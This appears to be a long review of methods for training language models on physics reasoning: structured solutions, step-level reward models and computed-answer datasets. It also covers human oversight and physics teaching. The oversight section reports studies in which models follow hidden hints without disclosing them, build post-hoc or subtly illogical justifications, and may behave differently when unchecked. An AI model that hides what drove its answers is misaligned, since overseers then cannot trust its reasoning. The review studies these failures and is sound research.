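| Rewritten from the key steps (80,000) | 31.0% | 41.4% | 52.3% |
| Best-scoring half of R1's reasoning (40,000) | 35.1% | 45.0% | 53.4% |

Averaged over three sets of physics questions, rewriting raised two models' scores by 5 and 8 points but lowered Llama's by 7. The rewritten text is a continuous narrative, so this tests orderly reasoning in general rather than LOCA's pairs. Rewriting also made the text about one-ninth as long, which could help or harm a model regardless of how the steps are ordered.

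### Choosing the better solutions

Selecting from R1's own reasoning worked better than rewriting it, with half as much data. Yu and colleagues scored each chain of thought on whether it covered the key steps without much else, whether it took them in the right order, and whether it kept making progress instead of going in circles. To check whether any smaller set would do as well, they also tried a random selection, which lowered the models' answer scores by 4.6, 15.3 and 8.0 points compared with selection by score. Dropping only the order criterion lowered the scores by between 5 and 11 points.

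This gain comes from better data, but not from fewer wrong answers, because Yu and colleagues had already required R1's second answer to match its first, allowing up to five retries, before they scored the reasoning. Their selection favours more direct solutions.

A high score also doesn't show that the physics is right. A program compares sentences by how similar their meanings are, and it would hardly distinguish the asteroid formula with its minus sign from the formula without it. The key steps also come from R1, so any mistake in them becomes part of the standard. The scores do track quality to some extent, since a physicist's ratings of 200 R1-Distill solutions had a correlation of 0.75 with the average of the three criteria. But correct solutions averaged 43.9 and incorrect ones 39.7, a difference too small to sort good solutions from bad.

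### A score for every step

Steps are also useful because a trainer can score them. A process reward model is a language model trained to score the steps of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. Both can pick the best of several solutions or provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

*Reason, Reward, Refine* gets its step scores from GPT-4o, which compares the small model's solution with the correct one and identifies the first wrong step. If that is step e of n, the reward is

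r = e / (n + 1)

A solution without errors gets a reward of 1. In the six-step block problem, a solution that wrongly uses N = mg at step 2 would get 2/7, or 0.29, and one that drops the factor of ½ at step 6 would get 6/7, or 0.86. A reward based only on the answer would give both solutions zero, so the step-based reward carries more information.

Adding six harmless steps to the beginning of the N = mg solution would also raise its score from 0.29 to 8/13, or 0.62, without improving the physics. Because training skips every solution that scores above 0.9, a model that makes its only mistake in the last of ten steps gets no correction.

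GPT-4o matches its feedback to the error in each solution it doesn't skip. If the model misread the problem, it has to reread it. If it used the wrong law, it gets the right formulas from a reference sheet. If it miscalculated, it gets the output of a program that does the calculation correctly. The model then revises its solution, and its training reward is based on the revised version.

The full method gained 11 to 21 points over the step-by-step prompt, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Training on the same structured solutions gave no average gain, so the format can't be the direct cause. The format is there to give GPT-4o numbered steps to refer to. But the study didn't test a reward for the final answer alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring steps rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The full method also went through the problems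 60 times, compared with 3 for ordinary training.

Choosing the right law remained the hardest part. Among LLaMA 3.2 1B's wrong solutions to one set of problems, the share with a misapplied concept fell from 90% to 69%, and the share with a calculation error from 55% to 28%. For Qwen and Phi, the share with a misapplied concept rose. Giving a model the correct formula during training did not reliably teach it when to use it.

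In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with outcome rewards, although not in physics. They trained a process reward model on about 16,600 solutions in several sciences, produced by a model using search and programming tools. To label a step, they had a model complete the solution several times from that point, and they counted the step as good if enough completions reached the reference answer. They also marked a step as bad if its program crashed or its search returned nothing.

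A label of this kind measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. A false side remark can get a good label because it doesn't affect the answer, and if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model, even a sound step can get a bad label.

Sci-PRM got an F1 score of 0.85 when judging physics steps that used tools, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5-Mini and 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter model that Sci-PRM started from. Zhao and colleagues then used Sci-PRM to improve that 8-billion-parameter model on biology and chemistry questions.

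| Method | Laboratory protocols | Molecular biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.0% | 37.5% | 60.1% |
| Most common of eight answers | 64.2% | 42.1% | 64.7% |
| Solution that Sci-PRM scores highest | 66.0% | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Training with an outcome reward model | 68.7% | 40.2% | 65.2% |
| Training with Sci-PRM | 69.6% | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Choosing solutions with Sci-PRM beat a simple vote by about two points. When used in training, Sci-PRM beat the outcome reward model by 0.9, 14.4 and 3.7 points. The researchers trained both reward models on the same data, so these differences are the clearest sign among these studies that feedback on steps helps in itself. However, one large gain and two small ones in other sciences are a weak basis for predicting results in physics.

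Sci-PRM is also less strict than LOCA, which fails a solution if any step fails. Sci-PRM adds up the step scores and subtracts a penalty for length, so good steps can make up for a bad one. For example, a solution with five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 totals 4.6 before the penalty. It outscores a flawless five-step solution, which totals 4.5, if the penalty is less than 0.1 per step.

The accuracy of step labels depends on the accuracy of the reference answers. Sci-PRM's sources include PHYSICS, the collection in which Fang and colleagues found 22 wrong answers in a sample of 100. When a reference answer is wrong, sound steps get bad labels because they lead away from it, while a step that repeats the answer key's mistake gets a good one. Sci-PRM's developers filtered their data and may have removed some of these cases. RLAWM's developers also trained on PHYSICS. Nobody has measured how much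 such errors harm training. An obvious experiment would be to run LOCA on the collection before training.

### Problems with a computed answer

Another way to avoid faulty answer keys is to calculate the answer before writing the question. *Infinite Problem Generator* stores physics formulas as small Python functions. A language model invents a problem around three to five of them, and a program that calls those functions has to produce a finite, sensible number. From 165 textbook problems, the system made 1,335 new ones in classical mechanics. Each new problem took 22 to 122 model requests.

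A program can run and still calculate the wrong quantity. In about 15% of the problems with four or more formulas, the program calculated intermediate values correctly but did not connect them to the requested quantity. Some values were also physically absurd, such as a car's acceleration being 20 times that of gravity. The researchers did not train a model on these problems, so their usefulness for training is unknown.

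In *TIRE*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did train models. They extracted 3,051 formulas from PHYSICS and another collection and recorded the conditions under which each formula holds, which LOCA's prompt has no instruction to do. A model wrote a program for each formula, and the researchers kept the program only if it passed its tests. The program calculated an answer from chosen inputs, a model wrote a question to match, and a larger model solved the question without seeing the answer. If the two answers agreed to within 5%, the solution went into the training set, which has 19,144 examples.

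Three models did better when trained on this set than on the same amount of data from any of five others, including one from Yu and colleagues. The average lead over the next-best set was 2.9 points. The lead was larger on the test whose problems had supplied some of the formulas than on the other three tests, where it was 1.7 to 3.3 points. The solutions in the six sets also came from different sources, so part of the lead may be due to a better teacher rather than the computed answers.

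Wu and colleagues checked only final answers, with a generous margin of 5%. In the problem of the block on the rough incline, the correct speed is 5.66 m/s. A solution that wrongly set the normal force equal to mg would give 5.42 m/s, which is 4.2% too low. It would pass the check, and the model would learn the wrong principle from it.

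## What a checked solution tells a human overseer

Training on checked solutions may make a model more accurate, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust its output. A written solution can help with that decision if it is valid, checkable and faithful. It is valid if its steps are true and lead to the answer. It is checkable if a competent person can tell in a reasonable time whether it is valid. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

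Each property can hold without the other two. For the block on the rough incline, for example, the correct speed is 5.7 m/s, and the prompt might include a colleague's answer.

| What the model does | Valid | Checkable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the colleague's 5.7 m/s, then supports it with a correct derivation spread over ten pages of undefined symbols | Yes | No | No |
| Copies the colleague's wrong 5.4 m/s, then supports it with six numbered steps, the second of which sets N = mg | No | Yes | No |
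| Ignores the colleague and writes out its real reasoning, a jumble of abandoned attempts that leaves out friction and ends at 7.0 m/s | No | No | Yes |

LOCA's reviewers test whether a solution is valid, and splitting the solution into principles and derivations should make this easier to check. The method does not test whether the solution is faithful.

### A justification, not a record

LOCA's augmenting model starts from a finished draft, and in the cleaning version it has to keep the draft's answer if it can. The rewritten solution is therefore an argument for an answer the model started with, and that argument can differ from the draft's, as the problem of the two metal cylinders showed.

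Other kinds of rewriting have the same effect. *ThinkTwice* (2026) describes a way to train a model to solve problems and to refine its own answers. In one example, the model had to show that (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6) is never more than ¼. In its first answer, which was 1,373 words long, the model tried to use the inequality z⁴ + 1 > 4z, found that it fails at z = 1, and switched to calculus. The refined answer is 374 words long and uses calculus almost from the start. It is easier to check, but a reader can no longer tell that the model first tried a false inequality.

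This loss does not affect whether an overseer can trust the answer, because valid steps lead to a valid answer regardless of what happened inside the model. An overseer with a sound derivation of 5.7 m/s can use that figure even if the model copied it.

The overseer can't tell from the derivation whether the model knows how to handle friction, or whether it would have rejected a wrong figure from the colleague. The overseer also can't tell whether the model settled on 5.7 m/s because of the physics or because it tends to agree with whatever answer is in the prompt.

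*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 article by John Pavlus in Quanta Magazine, discusses OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Pavlus that the company had released the model's chain of thought. It had actually released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. Mathematicians can check the proof, but the summary is weak evidence of how the model found it.

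Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares chains of thought to someone mumbling to jog their memory, where the words may help without describing any reasoning. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do, and dismisses some of the critical research as based on a quirk of obsolete models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that biologists use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, without knowing how it makes its predictions. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them.

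For many uses, Bubeck's position is enough. An engineer who needs the speed of one block and has a sound derivation gains little from knowing how the model thought of it. An overseer can also estimate a model's reliability without faithful reasoning, by checking a random sample of its solutions and assuming the rest are about as good. The estimate becomes unreliable when new problems differ from those in the sample, or when the model behaves differently if nobody is checking. In those cases, the overseer needs to know how the model reaches its answers, and a polished justification is poor evidence of that.

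### Do models disclose what drove their answers?

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by Anthropic researchers to make written reasoning more faithful by dividing it up. A model of the Claude 1.3 generation answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In one, it reasoned step by step. In another, it broke the question into subquestions and answered them all in one text. In a third, it answered each subquestion in a separate request, without seeing the original question.

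| | Step by step | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt favoured a particular answer | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Breaking the question up made the answer depend more on the written reasoning. But when the model wrote everything in one text, a biased prompt misled it more than it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Only separate requests protected it, and they lowered accuracy by about four points. LOCA's augmenting model writes all its steps in one pass, so its format resembles the version that gave no protection. Separate requests would be awkward in physics because a solver that can't see the whole problem may miss the condition that rules out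 a law.

Later experiments tested disclosure more directly. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the best-known of these experiments. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time in that experiment and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

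Models that reason at length produce both a chain of thought and a visible answer, and the two can differ. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer, and looked for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
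| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

The share that appeared only in the chain of thought varied from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at 93.0%, never mentioned a hint in a visible answer. Keyword searching is crude, because words such as "source" and "pattern" could easily appear by chance in a long chain of thought, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, evidence of a bad influence may already be missing from a visible solution before anyone rewrites it. An overseer who cares about such influences should keep the original chain of thought, where available, alongside the cleaned-up solution.

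Planted hints are unusual. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) instead looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. The paper also describes models using subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer to a hard mathematics problem look rigorously proved. A step-by-step review could catch those steps, faithful or not, because they are invalid.

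Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the easy problems, it usually still reached the right answer. Olympiad physics is more like the hard tasks, so its written steps probably matter more than in grade-school mathematics. But a model with special training in reasoning followed fewer of the errors, and all three models in the study were small.

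Reading a chain of thought is also a poor way to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model's reasoning from many points and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible mistake looked equally important. The first had no effect, while the second exposed a sign error and raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text did much worse at picking out such steps than measurement noise would explain.

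Some answers seem to precede the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Altering that activity changed the model's answer, and the model sometimes supported the new one with false premises or a conclusion that did not follow.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across models and sets of questions. An overseer therefore has to check validity and faithfulness separately. Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, school or competition mathematics, and models far weaker than the current ones. Because the leading companies keep their raw chains of thought private, outsiders can't easily repeat the tests on the models that matter most.

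### How well people find the errors

Even an overseer who wants only a sound argument must be able to check it. Jian and colleagues call LOCA's solutions "highly readable" and suggest the work points towards trustworthy partners in research and education, but they support this with exam scores rather than a test of readers. Fang and colleagues present the structured steps as a verifiable basis for accepting or rejecting an answer. Their experts worked from the rewritten solutions when listing the wrong answers, but the resulting residual error rate doesn't show whether they were faster or missed fewer errors than with the originals.

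The closest available test used grade-school mathematics. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 undergraduates each judge ten solutions of four to seven steps. Some students saw plain text, and others saw the same content in one of three interactive formats, each with a problem summary and colour-coded quantities. One format revealed the text a step at a time, another looked like a computer program, and the third was a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those calculated from it.

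| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column of results is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong and a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The interactive formats might only have made students more willing to reject a solution. Identifying the wrong step is harder to do by guessing, and students using the interactive formats did so 13 to 19 percentage points more often than those using plain text. The differences in time between pairs of formats were not statistically significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time,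 which is unlikely to be right for all three.

These results give LOCA some support, since its olympiad version also restates the problem and separates the steps. But Zhou and colleagues changed several features at once, and none of their formats separated principles from derivations. They also planted the errors in short problems that every student could have solved. On the much harder physics in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, people often disagreed about which step went wrong first. A better test would time physicists as they check the same solutions in both forms, with about half of the solutions wrong because of a model's own mistakes.

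### Can good structure make a wrong solution convincing?

An orderly solution is easier to check, but it may also reassure readers who don't check it carefully. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one example of an AI model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
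|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice and the most common in the reasoning that models produced naturally. LOCA therefore addresses the right weakness when it tries to fill in missing steps, but it can't help if the model never identifies the missing force or condition.

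Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone. It hardly changed how much they agreed with the conclusion or trusted the system. These results concern moral questions, whereas in physics a reader can recalculate a result. The finding about tone is still relevant to LOCA because a boxed law looks equally authoritative whether or not it applies.

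Studies of AI advice have found similar problems. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions and found that a model's arguments could make even implausible answers seem more plausible.

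The students in Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, caught more errors when the solutions had more structure. This is probably in part because their task was to look for errors and nearly every solution had one, whereas people who take advice from an AI are mainly trying to reach a decision. The overseer of a strong model also looks for errors but seldom finds any. After reading dozens of sound solutions in the same neat format, the overseer may well stop checking whether each boxed law applies.

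Rewriting can also remove useful warning signs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that inconsistencies in an explanation made people less likely to rely on a wrong answer. The violin solution had such an inconsistency, because it argued about the amplitude when the question was about the frequency. A model told to preserve the answer while rewriting might replace that argument with a smoother one. If the new argument is invalid, the reader loses the clue that something was wrong. None of these studies compared tidy and untidy versions of the same wrong physics solution, so the size of this danger is unknown.

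### Shorter steps, longer solutions

Splitting a solution makes each step easier to check but leaves more steps to check. Suppose a draft has 8 steps that each take a physicist a minute to check, and the split version has 24. Splitting saves time only if the average step now takes less than 20 seconds. That seems realistic for a substitution, but not for deciding whether an approximation holds, which takes as long as before. The gain is probably largest when the draft skipped work that the reader would have to reconstruct.

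A rewritten solution of 24 steps is longer than most textbook answers but much shorter than the reasoning a model may otherwise give the reader. Du and colleagues found that even a small model in thinking mode typically wrote hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about reading such text. Several found it too long and lacking a summary, and four couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Numbered equations and stated principles address the difficulty of tracing conclusions, and may be worth some extra length.

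The format could save a physicist more time if they judged the principles and left the algebra to software, which checks it more reliably than a tired reader. But they would still have to read the text around the boxes, where the apple solution stated its most important assumption.

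## Use in teaching physics

Physicists usually know when a law applies, but students are still learning this, so a format that states the law behind every step might suit them well. Fang and colleagues write that LOCA's solutions can "serve as effective educational tools", though neither LOCA paper tests them on students. However, physics teachers were separating principles from their application long before language models existed, and research on their students gives some idea of what to expect.

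### What experts see in a problem

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight physics PhD students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the problems into groups by how similar their solutions would be, without pencil or paper.

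The undergraduates and the PhD students both sorted the problems into eight or nine groups on average, but for different reasons. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs together, and seven grouped two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the PhD students grouped two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved with conservation of energy. The PhD students took 45 seconds per problem, while the undergraduates took 30.

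For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 20 problems that combined the same objects with different laws. One undergraduate labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although both depended mainly on conservation of momentum. So a student can name a principle while looking only at a problem's surface features. A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 problems the same way the researchers had.

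The difference between experts and beginners is less sharp than these small samples suggest. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than 100 students each, and many of these students sorted the problems about as well as graduate students did. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that even experts, who relied mostly on principles, did worse when problems looked alike.

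### Principle, justification and plan

Sorting experiments show what experts notice, but not whether teaching beginners to look for principles makes them better at physics. Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues came closer to testing this by having beginners answer a structured series of questions about a problem's principles, concepts and procedures. Afterwards, their judgements of which problems had similar solutions were more like those of experts.

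Other researchers applied the idea in ordinary courses. *Using qualitative problem-solving strategies to highlight the role of conceptual knowledge* (1996) describes a university course in which the instructors presented written strategies in lectures and homework solutions, and students wrote their own. The strategies helped students choose suitable principles and remember the main ones months after the course. Instructors could also see from the strategies what students had misunderstood.

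Teachers at three high schools later used a version called Conceptual Problem Solving. Before calculating, students wrote down the principle, a justification for using it and a plan. Their classes scored higher on tests of concepts and problem solving than traditionally taught classes.

In a 1997 experiment, Huffman randomly assigned eight high-school classes, with 145 students in all, to learn either an explicit problem-solving strategy or the one in their textbook. The explicit strategy made students' written descriptions of the physics better and more complete, but this does not necessarily mean that they understood more. With only four classes in each group, one unusually good teacher could also have affected the result.

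LOCA's format resembles these methods but leaves out the justification. Under these methods, a student who wanted to use conservation of mechanical energy for the block on the rough incline would have to justify it by writing that friction does no work, and might then notice the mistake.

A finished LOCA solution also contains only the law that passed review, so the reader doesn't see how it was chosen or learn why a tempting alternative fails. In *On the teaching and learning of physics*, Rojas (2009) proposes a six-step method in which students first write down several laws that might help and then pick one. The paper reports no trial of the method, but the method does make students practise choosing.

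*How students blend conceptual and formal mathematical reasoning in solving physics problems* (2011) questions another feature of concept-first teaching, its treatment of equations. Students can keep thinking about the physics while they do the algebra. In the block problem, the kinetic energy at the bottom is mgL sin θ − μmgL cos θ. A student can read this as the energy gained from gravity minus the energy lost to friction, and see that the block moves faster when there is less friction. Students who learn that the physics belongs in the box and the mathematics below it may stop reading equations this way.

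### Naming a law and using it

The study closest to a test of LOCA's format used human-written solutions. Lin and Singh (2010), in *Using Analogy to Solve a Three-Step Physics Problem*, had 398 introductory students solve a problem about two equal balls of putty hanging on strings. One ball swings down from height h₀, hits and sticks to the other, and the pair swings up together. The students had to find how high the pair rises.

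Conservation of energy gives the first ball's speed at the bottom. The collision halves that speed, by conservation of momentum, and conservation of energy then gives the final height, h₀/4. The most common mistake among students who had no help was to forget momentum and set the initial energy equal to the final energy, which gives h₀/2.

Three groups of students also received a solved example in which a person runs, jumps onto a stationary snowboard and slides up a slope with it. The example has only two steps, the collision and the rise. Its solution explained why each principle applied and how to use it, so it gave the justification that LOCA's format lacks. The table shows the average scores out of 10 on the putty problem.

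| What students did | Course with calculus | Course without calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the putty problem with no example | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Studied the example, then solved both problems | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Tried the putty problem, studied the example, tried again | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Had the example and a hint naming the principles | 6.7 | 5.2 |

All three groups with the example did significantly better than the group without it in the course without calculus, but none did in the course with calculus. Students had a hint to use conservation of energy and conservation of momentum, and possibly to use conservation of energy twice, but they still lost a third to a half of the marks.

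After reading the example, many students remembered to use conservation of momentum. Some correctly calculated that the collision halves the speed, then ignored this result and equated the energies at the start and end as before. These students named the right law and applied it correctly, but did not see how it contributed to the answer.

Lin and Singh's marking scheme scores these abilities separately, with 3 points for invoking the principles, 5 for applying them and 2 for using the momentum result to find the height. A student who named every law and did nothing else would get 3 out of 10. Lin and Singh report only total scores, so it isn't clear how many students invoked a principle without being able to use it.

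The researchers think the main difficulty was dividing the problem into parts and connecting them. In a companion study, students transferred what they had learned reasonably well from a two-step example to a new two-step problem. The difficulty of dividing problems is a concern for LOCA, which does the dividing for the student. Each atomic step may be easy to follow, but the solution doesn't explain how someone would think of those steps in that order. The plan in Conceptual Problem Solving is meant to supply that explanation.

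### When worked steps help

Students often learn more from studying a solved problem than from trying to solve the same problem unaided, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. The likely reason, which Leonard, Gerace and Dufresne (1999) describe in *Concept-Based Problem Solving*, is that beginners tend to search for equations that contain the unknown quantity, which leaves them little attention for learning. Solving more problems can strengthen this habit, while studying a worked solution removes the need to search.

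The benefit shrinks as students learn more and can become a disadvantage, because advanced students have to read steps they could have supplied themselves. Lin and Singh's results fit this pattern. The example raised scores by 2.2 to 2.9 points in the course without calculus, but changed them by only −0.1 to 0.9 points in the stronger course, even though students there still had room to improve. A solution that spells out every step is probably most useful near the start of a topic, and a teacher could later remove steps for students to fill in.

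Following a solution is also much easier than producing one. Students who studied the snowboard example and then had to reproduce it scored 9.5 in the course with calculus and 8.3 in the one without. On the putty problem, they scored 6.3 and 4.5. Anyone who saw only the snowboard scores would have thought the students understood the method.

Students may benefit from attempting a problem before reading a solution. The students who did so had the highest average in the stronger course and tied for the highest in the other, although they also attempted the putty problem twice. Researchers who pooled many such comparisons across subjects found an advantage for problem solving before instruction. A tool that displays a complete LOCA solution as soon as a student enters a question would take away that first attempt.

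The choice of examples also matters. Leonard and colleagues report that many students think the normal force always points straight up, because it did in every example they had seen. A set of LOCA solutions about blocks on level ground could teach the same mistake by boxing N = mg each time. Leonard and colleagues think that telling students which features to notice is not enough, so the examples have to vary.

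In *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, Bralin and Rebello (2025) similarly advise, based on earlier research, that students should see at least two examples of each kind of problem, in a consistent format, and practise explaining the steps to themselves. LOCA provides the consistent format, but the teacher has to arrange the examples and the practice. Students may also have less reason to work out an explanation when the solution already includes one.

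### AI explanations and marking

Bralin and Rebello also tested whether a model was reliable enough to write examples. They had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now outdated, solve 408 problems from a standard introductory textbook five times each. It got all five answers right on 94% of the problems, but on only 76% of those in one of the two chapters on waves.

One of o3-mini's failures shows what a student might miss. A particle moves anticlockwise in a circle at constant speed, and the problem gives its acceleration at two moments three seconds apart. The accelerations are perpendicular, so the particle has gone either a quarter or three quarters of the way round. Their directions show that it was three quarters, but o3-mini considered only a quarter, which would make the radius 26 m instead of 2.9 m. Every line in such a solution can look reasonable to a beginner, who would learn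 to overlook the three-quarter case.

Current models make fewer mistakes, but a correct solution can still be a poor explanation. *PhysicsSolutionAgent* describes a system that turns solutions into animated videos of up to six minutes. AI models gave 32 of its videos an average score of about 3.8 out of 5. In their own inspection, the developers found faults in the layout and in how the AI judged images. The most frequent complaint in the automated reviews was repetition.

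That score is a poor measure of how well the videos teach. Visual quality counts for 60% of it, the quality of the explanation for 10% and the quality of the solution for 5%, so a video whose solution scored zero instead of full marks would lose only 0.25 points for it. The developers did not test whether anyone learned from the videos. A video for a hard problem took 19 minutes to make, which they consider too slow for live tutoring.

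AI may be better suited to marking students' work, because a teacher usually has a correct solution. The tests on PhysReason showed that models are much better at locating an error when they can compare each step with a reference solution. An AI tutor without one would often point a student to the wrong line. However, the tests used solutions written by AI models. Students leave out more and make different mistakes, and a marker that follows the reference too closely may penalise a valid alternative method.

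LOCA's two reviewers could give separate marks for choosing a principle and for applying it, much as Lin and Singh's scheme does. They would need a third check for students who find the speed after the collision and then don't use it. The reviewers should reject the false energy equation these students write next, but it would be more helpful to tell them that they already have the result needed to replace it.

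### A trial with students

A good trial of LOCA-style solutions would randomly assign students within each class to one of three groups. One group would study ordinary worked solutions, and another would study the same solutions split into principles and derivations. The third would get the split version with the principles left blank, and would fill them in and justify them before seeing the answers. Physicists would check all the solutions first, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the result. Because the split versions are longer, every group should have the same study time.

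Students would then solve new problems without help. Some problems should look different from the examples but use the same law, and others should look the same but need a different law, as in Chi and colleagues' second experiment. Markers who don't know which group a student was in should report separate scores for choosing principles, applying them and connecting the steps. A trial of LOCA should also test students again three months later and include transfer to real-world situations, as did a project with high-school students that the Institute of Education Sciences describes in *Conceptual analysis and student learning physics*.

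If the second group did better than the first, the improvement would come from the format itself. If only the third group did better, the improvement would come from having students choose and justify the principles, which a teacher can ask for without any AI. Each group would need about 175 students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and more to test whether beginners and advanced students respond differently.
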